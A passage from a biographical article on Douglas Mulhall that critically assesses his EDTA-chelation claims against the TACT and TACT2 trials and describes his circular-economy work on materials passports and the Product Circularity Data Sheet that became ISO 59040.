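In 2023 Mulhall returned to popular medicine with *Discovering the Nature of Longevity*, published by MolekTechs Media. *The Story of NanobacTX* is a companion to it, and he published an abridged first chapter in the *Townsend Letter*, an alternative medicine magazine, on 2 December 2023. ThriftBooks also lists his undated *Has Heart Disease Been Cured?*

The longevity book has a broader argument than *The Calcium Bomb*. Mulhall now blames "hidden stress", his term for low levels of heavy metals and infections that doctors rarely detect. He argues that these cause oxidative stress, which chemically damages the body's tissues from early in life. The damage leads to inflammation, which causes more damage, and over decades the arteries harden and block. The podcast *Discovering the Nature of Health with Douglas Mulhall* traces the exposure to water, air, food,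 consumer products and vehicles. His claim about metals has better support than his earlier one about nanobacteria, because the American Heart Association recognised lead, cadmium and arsenic as risk factors for heart disease in 2023.

The companion book is about Gary Mezo, a physician associate (a clinician without a medical degree who diagnoses and treats patients) who says he invented the EDTA formula in 1997. Mezo had scanned about ninety of his patients and found that intravenous chelation lowered their calcium scores only briefly. He concluded that EDTA alone was "unroofing" the calcifying particles, releasing them to settle elsewhere. The particles described in *The Calcium Bomb* therefore still appear in 2023, under the name "calcifying nanoparticles".

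The product has changed more than the theory. Mezo replaced the suppository with capsules, dropped tetracycline and began to sell the formula as a manufactured dietary supplement, at $199 for 30 days. American rules forbid the company from claiming that a supplement treats a disease. Mulhall finds this strange, and argues that supplement makers cannot afford the trials needed to make such claims. He also writes that a compound that has survived 20 years of intense regulatory scrutiny "warrants attention". But the dispute he describes with the US Food and Drug Administration was about the wording of company websites, and the closing letter of 2017 settled that question without finding that the capsules work. The 2004 trial cannot show that they work either, because its patients took tetracycline and a different form of EDTA.

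Clemson University's *Elastrin Therapeutics* lists Mulhall as one of the four founders of the company of that name, which is developing treatments that target the elastic fibres in hardened arteries and other damaged tissue. The company is separate from Mezo's.

### The chelation trials

Two large randomised trials have tested EDTA in people who had survived a heart attack. *Effect of disodium EDTA chelation regimen on cardiovascular events* (Lamas, Goertz and colleagues, 2013) reported the first, known as TACT. The researchers gave 1,708 patients 40 infusions of either a placebo or a solution containing 3 g of EDTA, vitamins and other ingredients. Over a median of 55 months, 26% of the chelation group and 30% of the placebo group died, had another heart attack or a stroke, needed a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery, or went to hospital with chest pain.

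That difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.035, where the limit was 0.036). More patients withdrew consent in the placebo group, 174 against 115, which could mean some had guessed what they were getting. Many of the events were artery procedures, which depend partly on what patients and doctors decide. Lamas and colleagues did not think the result justified routine use.

In his 2023 notes in the *Townsend Letter*, Mulhall wrote that TACT had shown a sustained reduction in heart attacks. Heart attacks alone were less common with chelation (6% against 8%), but the margin of error ran from a 46% reduction to an 11% increase. He correctly added that the trial had not measured calcium scores. TACT also weakens his older complaint that nobody will study a cheap treatment, because the NIH funded the trial and enrolment began in 2003, before *The Calcium Bomb* appeared.

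*The effect of an EDTA-based chelation regimen on patients with diabetes mellitus* (2014) reports that the apparent benefit in TACT was especially large among the 633 patients with diabetes. The second trial, TACT2, therefore enrolled only people with diabetes. In *Edetate Disodium-Based Chelation for Patients With a Previous Myocardial Infarction and Diabetes*, Lamas, Anstrom and colleagues (2024) found no benefit among 959 patients. One of the same kinds of event occurred in 35.6% of patients given chelation and 35.7% of those given placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy 2* (2024) notes that more patients were taking effective modern heart and diabetes drugs than in TACT, which might have hidden a small effect, but concludes that the findings do not support chelation after a heart attack, with or without diabetes.

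Neither trial tested Mezo's formula. The patients received EDTA through a vein, usually once a week, and no tetracycline. Mezo could also say that he would expect this result from EDTA without his other ingredients. There is now evidence against part of that reply, because some TACT2 patients also took high doses of vitamins and minerals. *Multivitamins After Myocardial Infarction in Patients With Diabetes* reports that these did not reduce heart attacks and other major events, with or without chelation. The amino acids, enzymes and plant extracts in the formula have not been tested in a trial of this kind.

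TACT2 bears more directly on what Mulhall has said about heavy metals. In an interview on the podcast Best Holistic Life, he called for screening people for heavy metals and for tighter limits on metals in food and water, especially to protect children. According to the programme's summary, he also said clinical trials had shown that intravenous chelation is an effective way to remove metals and restore circulation. The episode came out on 6 April 2024, within days of the first public report on TACT2, so he probably recorded it without knowing the result.

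In TACT2, the infusions lowered the median blood lead level in the chelation group by 62%, from 9.03 to 3.46 micrograms per litre, while the placebo group's level hardly changed. Yet the two groups had almost the same number of heart attacks, deaths and other events. Mulhall could answer that lead does its harm over decades, as his account of hidden stress implies, and that these patients had a median age of 67. But in that case, removing lead so late may not repair their arteries, and the stronger part of his argument is for keeping it out of food and water.

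## Circular-economy research and product data, from about 2007

While he was writing about heavy metals and the heart, Mulhall also returned to Braungart's field, the recovery of materials from products and buildings. He worked at three universities. Published papers confirm these affiliations but not their start or end dates.

The earliest was the Rotterdam School of Management at Erasmus University, where Braungart held the Cradle to Cradle for Innovation and Quality chair from 2009 to 2017, according to Leuphana University's *Prof. Dr. Michael Braungart*. A 2010 journal article lists Mulhall at Erasmus, and Architect's *New Guidance on Cradle to Cradle Criteria* calls him a senior researcher at the chair. Because Braungart's chair began in 2009, if Mulhall was already working with him again in 2007, it must have been elsewhere.

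Braungart was also a visiting professor at Delft University of Technology from 2011 and an honorary professor at the Technical University of Munich from 2012, both until 2017. Mulhall may have come to both universities through him, but his own connection with them lasted longer. *The Product Circularity Data Sheet* (Mulhall, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) still listed him at Delft's Department of Building Services and a Munich institute for energy-efficient building, as well as at PositiveImpaKT, a circular-economy consultancy in Luxembourg.

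Mulhall and a colleague, Diana den Held, spoke for the Rotterdam chair in Club of Amsterdam's *Burning Issues* in about 2011. Mulhall's main worry was soil, as it had been in the Brazilian sewage project. He said, without giving a source, that the world had lost more than half of its farm topsoil. He argued that nutrients burned with mixed waste cannot go back to the land, and that the mined phosphate farmers use instead contains uranium and other heavy metals. Den Held talked about products. A company that takes a product apart can return a material to the cycle if it knows where the material is, and much of Mulhall's later research aimed to supply that information.

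### Buildings as stores of materials

By 2010 many architects had heard of Cradle to Cradle but did not know how to apply it to a building. Fabric Architecture's *Cradle to Cradle criteria for the built environment* (2010) gives this as the reason for a 20-page booklet by Mulhall and Braungart, which a Dutch publisher sold as the authorised version. The two also published the criteria in a Basque economics journal, as *Cradle To Cradle criteria for the built environment* (2010). Cradle to Cradle has three principles: treat waste as a resource, run on current solar energy and support diversity. Mulhall and Braungart turned these into criteria that a planner can measure, and added advice on finance and contracts.

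A study published by the Flemish government found that builders often cannot easily remove materials once they have fixed them in place. A carpet tile or a partition wall is easier to return to its maker than a poured concrete floor. The study reported better prospects for single products and building elements, where Cradle to Cradle had encouraged leasing agreements and different construction methods.

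Hansen, Braungart and Mulhall took the idea further in a 2012 encyclopedia entry, "Resource Re-Pletion, Role of Buildings", which treats a building as a store of materials for later use. A demolition firm that finds a steel beam of unknown grade will probably sell it as scrap, because an engineer can't safely use it in a new structure without testing it. If a record gives the beam's grade and how it is bolted in, another builder might reuse it whole. The entry called such records "nutrient certificates" or materials passports, and its full title presents them as a counterpart to emissions trading. They would make well-documented materials worth more, whereas emissions trading makes pollution expensive.

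Because buildings last a long time, developers have less incentive to pay for records of the materials in them. If the materials in an office will be worth €1 million when it is taken down in 50 years, they are worth only about €141,000 today at a discount rate of 4% a year (1,000,000 ÷ 1.04⁵⁰), and the developer may have sold the building long before then. The incentive is much stronger for carpets, lighting and interior walls, which owners replace every ten or twenty years.

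*Materials Banking and Resource Repletion, Role of Buildings, and Materials Passports* (Hansen, Braungart and Mulhall, 2018) updated the entry. It distinguishes "biobased" materials, which come from living things, from "biodegradable" ones, which break down in nature. People often confuse the two, but some plastics made from petroleum are also biodegradable. Hansen and colleagues therefore want designers to judge a material by whether it will actually return to nature or to industry after use. Mulhall's 2004 column on nanotechnology gave a similar rule, that every product should have a known way of coming apart.

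### Materials passports and the European project

In *Materials Passports*, Luscuere traces the idea to the 2012 entry and dates the term "nutrient certificates" to 2003. Luscuere later wrote reports with Mulhall, so this is a colleague's account, but it is still good evidence that the entry influenced Buildings as Materials Banks (BAMB), an EU-funded research project that ran until 2019. BAMB's *Materials Passports* explains the focus on construction, which is among the largest users of resources and producers of waste.

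*Creating Buildings with Positive Impacts* (Mulhall, Braungart and Hansen, 2019), a guide for owners and developers, notes that Mulhall and Hansen helped to develop and carry out the BAMB project. The project's own reports support this, listing Mulhall first of nine authors on its 2017 framework for materials passports and third of five on its 2019 report on passports in operation.

EPEA led the work on passports and based it on its own product passport. Some of the researchers noticed that companies disliked long questionnaires because of the time needed to complete them. The 2019 report recommended a standard data format, which would make passports safer and faster to introduce.

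### Venlo and Luxembourg

Mulhall was reportedly also involved in Venlo City Hall, a Dutch building known for its use of Cradle to Cradle, but there is little evidence for this. Mulhall and Braungart (2017), in *Cradle to Cradle för den byggda miljön*, the Swedish translation of their booklet, include a picture of the city hall and credit it to the architects, Kraaijvanger. The picture suggests that they considered the building a good example, but it does not show that Mulhall worked on it. He could have advised the city or the architects through Braungart's institutes, and a project record naming him would confirm his involvement.

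In 2014 EPEA published a national roadmap, *Luxembourg as a Knowledge Capital and Testing Ground for the Circular Economy*, by Hansen, Mulhall and M. Zils. Mulhall also co-wrote a 2018 study on applying circular-economy principles in the country's business parks.

### The Product Circularity Data Sheet

In 2018 Luxembourg's Ministry of the Economy started a project to create the standard format that BAMB would soon recommend. The consultancy PositiveImpaKT won the first contract to support the project, which produced the Product Circularity Data Sheet (PCDS), a standard form of true-or-false statements about how far a product can be repaired, dismantled, reused or recycled. The 2022 paper in *Energies*, with Mulhall as first author, describes how the ministry, PositiveImpaKT and more than 50 organisations developed the form.

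The paper starts from the problem of incompatible data. Researchers do not agree on what a circular economy is, so each platform that collects product data has its own questions and format. A small pump maker that sells to builders and car makers may have to give the same facts several times in different forms. It may also refuse, because a rival could use a full list of ingredients to copy the product. Existing data also contain errors. Mulhall and colleagues cite evidence of regular breaches of EU chemicals law and of mistakes in the safety data sheets that accompany chemicals.

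They mention in passing a growing concern that AI-supported data gathering could infringe trade secrets, but they do not explain how. One possibility is that software could combine many harmless facts, such as a product's weight, suppliers and patents, to work out a recipe that no single fact reveals. They cite the concern only as a reason for stronger data security, and later mention that AI-assisted algorithms might help keep different versions of the form compatible.

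The researchers first found more than 50 existing schemes, then chose 13 for closer study and plotted them on a graph. One axis showed the share of the market that each scheme might reach, which they judged mostly from what the participants knew. The other showed its emphasis on circularity, measured by how many of seven subjects it covered: composition, toxicity, sourcing, repair, longer life, disassembly and recycling. A scheme that covered more than five counted as high. This measures breadth rather than quality, since one vague question about repair counts as much as a detailed test. The researchers did not publish the graph because it might affect competition between the schemes, so outsiders cannot check the placements.

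In July 2019 they asked participating companies what made it hard to get the data needed to judge a product. Twenty-five people answered online, and others took part in workshops. These people belonged to groups that had volunteered for the project, so their answers help show what interested companies wanted, but not how common each difficulty was across industry.

The project had a four-member supervisory group, a data working group of about 15 and a wider group of about 35 that gave feedback. Between mid-2018 and mid-2021 they held three webinars, nine subgroup sessions and one in-person meeting. Manufacturers of building products and everyday consumer goods then tried the form. Four of them tested it along their supply chains, with each supplier filling in its own sheet. This was the most realistic test, because a manufacturer often does not know what its suppliers' parts contain.

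### A window on the form

The manufacturer fills in the form and normally keeps it on its own website, so there is no central database for a rival to search. The manufacturer describes how it designed the product to be used, without predicting what the next owner will do with it, and the form gives no score. 3E's *Product Circularity Data Sheets* lists the five sections of the early version: general information, composition, better use, disassembly and reuse.

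The 2022 paper uses a window to show how the data would travel from suppliers to recyclers. The example below is a window with a plastic frame, the product that Braungart and the PVC industry disagreed over. Its statements paraphrase the form in simplified terms.

| Statement | Answer | What a buyer or recycler learns | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frame contains recycled plastic. | True, 25–50% | Old plastic went into the frame | The exact share, the recipe and the supplier |
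| No part contains a listed hazardous substance above 0.1%. | False | Someone must check before recycling it | Which substance, and how much |
| A worker can remove the glass without breaking it. | True | The glass and frame can go to different factories | How the factory makes the joint |
| Anyone can replace the handle. | False | The owner will need a professional | The design of the lock |

Suppliers' sheets can automatically fill in part of the window's sheet. If the 20 kg frame contains 5–10 kg of recycled material and the 30 kg of glass contains none, the 50 kg window is 10–20% recycled. The window maker can work this out without learning the frame supplier's recipe.

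Hazardous substances need more care. Suppose a window's rubber seal weighs half a kilogram and is 1% lead. That is 5 grams of lead, or 0.01% of the window's weight. If the form applied the 0.1% limit to the window instead of to each part, the supplier would have to answer "false" for the seal, but the window maker could answer "true" for the finished product. The record would then omit lead that was still in the window. This is much like the dilution that Braungart complained about. EU chemicals law avoids the problem by applying its 0.1% reporting limit to each component.

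Ease of disassembly has to be assessed for the finished window, because it cannot be found by adding up results for each part. The glass and the frame may both be easy to recycle, but if the factory glues them together, a recycler may be unable to separate them.

Confidentiality causes the most difficulty in the second row of the table. A recycler who reads "false" knows there is a problem, but must know whether it is lead, cadmium or something else before deciding what to do with the frame. The form would have to name the substance, which would reveal part of the manufacturer's secret. True-or-false answers can reduce this conflict by limiting what each answer reveals, but they cannot remove it.

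### What was unfinished in 2022

Mulhall and his colleagues had met the first of their three aims by finishing and testing a form. They acknowledged that they could not yet tell whether it made data easier to share or encouraged better products, because the computer system for exchanging sheets was still being built. Only a few industries and very few small companies had tried the form. Mulhall and his colleagues thought the biggest risk was that each industry would make its own version, which would bring back the problem the form was supposed to solve.

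Above all, the auditing procedure was unfinished and nobody had decided who would govern the scheme. Without an audit, an answer of "true" is only the manufacturer's claim. A company that has never tested its seals for lead could give the same answer as one that tests every batch.

The authors also had an interest in the scheme's success, as they disclosed that they had received salaries or other funding from PositiveImpaKT, which the ministry was paying to help establish the PCDS. Two of them were principals in the firm. Their account of how the form was made is detailed and credible, but researchers without that connection would be needed to test fairly whether it works.

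### The ISO standard

Luxembourg took the form to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, ISO took up the project in 2021, with Jérôme Petry chairing the working group. The 2022 paper thanks Petry, then at the ministry, for leading the ISO effort. National standards bodies had until 19 December 2024 to vote on the final draft, and ISO published it as ISO 59040 in February 2025.

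ISO's *Circular economy — Product circularity data sheet* (2025) has a wider scope than the five-part form. It covers the materials that go into a product, the energy and water used to make it, its durability, what can happen to it after use, and environmental benefits. A supplier can claim to meet the standard by answering the mandatory statements but not the additional ones, so two conforming sheets may contain very different amounts of information. The standard also has clauses on governance and on checking that sheets conform, the two subjects still open in 2022.

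Mulhall helped to develop and describe the early form, but an ISO committee wrote the standard, whose foreword names no individual authors. The 2022 paper describes the PCDS as open source and accessible to anybody, but ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45-page text.

Terra Matters, a mostly state-owned body that Luxembourg's Ministry of the Economy and Chamber of Commerce set up in 2022, now runs the scheme. In November 2024 the ministry announced in *Luxembourg Launches its PCDS Platform to Ensure Transparency Across Supply Chains* that companies could create, exchange and authenticate sheets on the Terra Matters website. Terra Matters also trains and accredits people to issue them.

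It is hard to say how many companies use the PCDS, because there seems to be no public count of completed sheets. Luxembourg.public.lu's *The circular economy* reports that more than 50 companies from 12 countries joined the project during its development. The only detailed case it describes is Geobloc, a Luxembourg maker of clay bricks, which completed its first sheet and then reviewed how it manages its resources. A clay brick has few ingredients, so it is an easier test than a window or a washing machine.

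IMS Luxembourg, a business network, estimates that a sheet of 130 statements takes an hour and a half to complete. At that rate, a company with 500 products would need about 750 hours to complete a sheet for each one. The estimate probably assumes that the company already has the answers, but Geobloc had to go back to its suppliers for better data.

Accounts of the auditing differ. The government's page describes checks by independent third parties as part of the system, and Geobloc adopted an external verification procedure. But Circulab's *PCDS*, an interview with the head of Terra Matters from around the time the standard came out, describes the audit function as still to come and governance as still in progress. Circulab is a certified issuer of the sheets, so it has no obvious reason to understate the scheme's progress. The audit function may have become available since then.

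Mulhall and colleagues designed the PCDS to supply data to the EU's digital product passport, not to replace it. The passport is an electronic record that European law will require for many kinds of product. The EU adopted the main law, its ecodesign regulation, in 2024 and is setting the detailed rules one product group at a time. The European Environment Agency describes the PCDS as anticipating the regulation. A company that has already collected its suppliers' answers will have less to do when a passport becomes compulsory, but it will need more than a completed sheet. With some exemptions, the regulation provides for information on the name, location and concentration of substances of concern, which for the window would mean telling the recycler that the seal contains lead.
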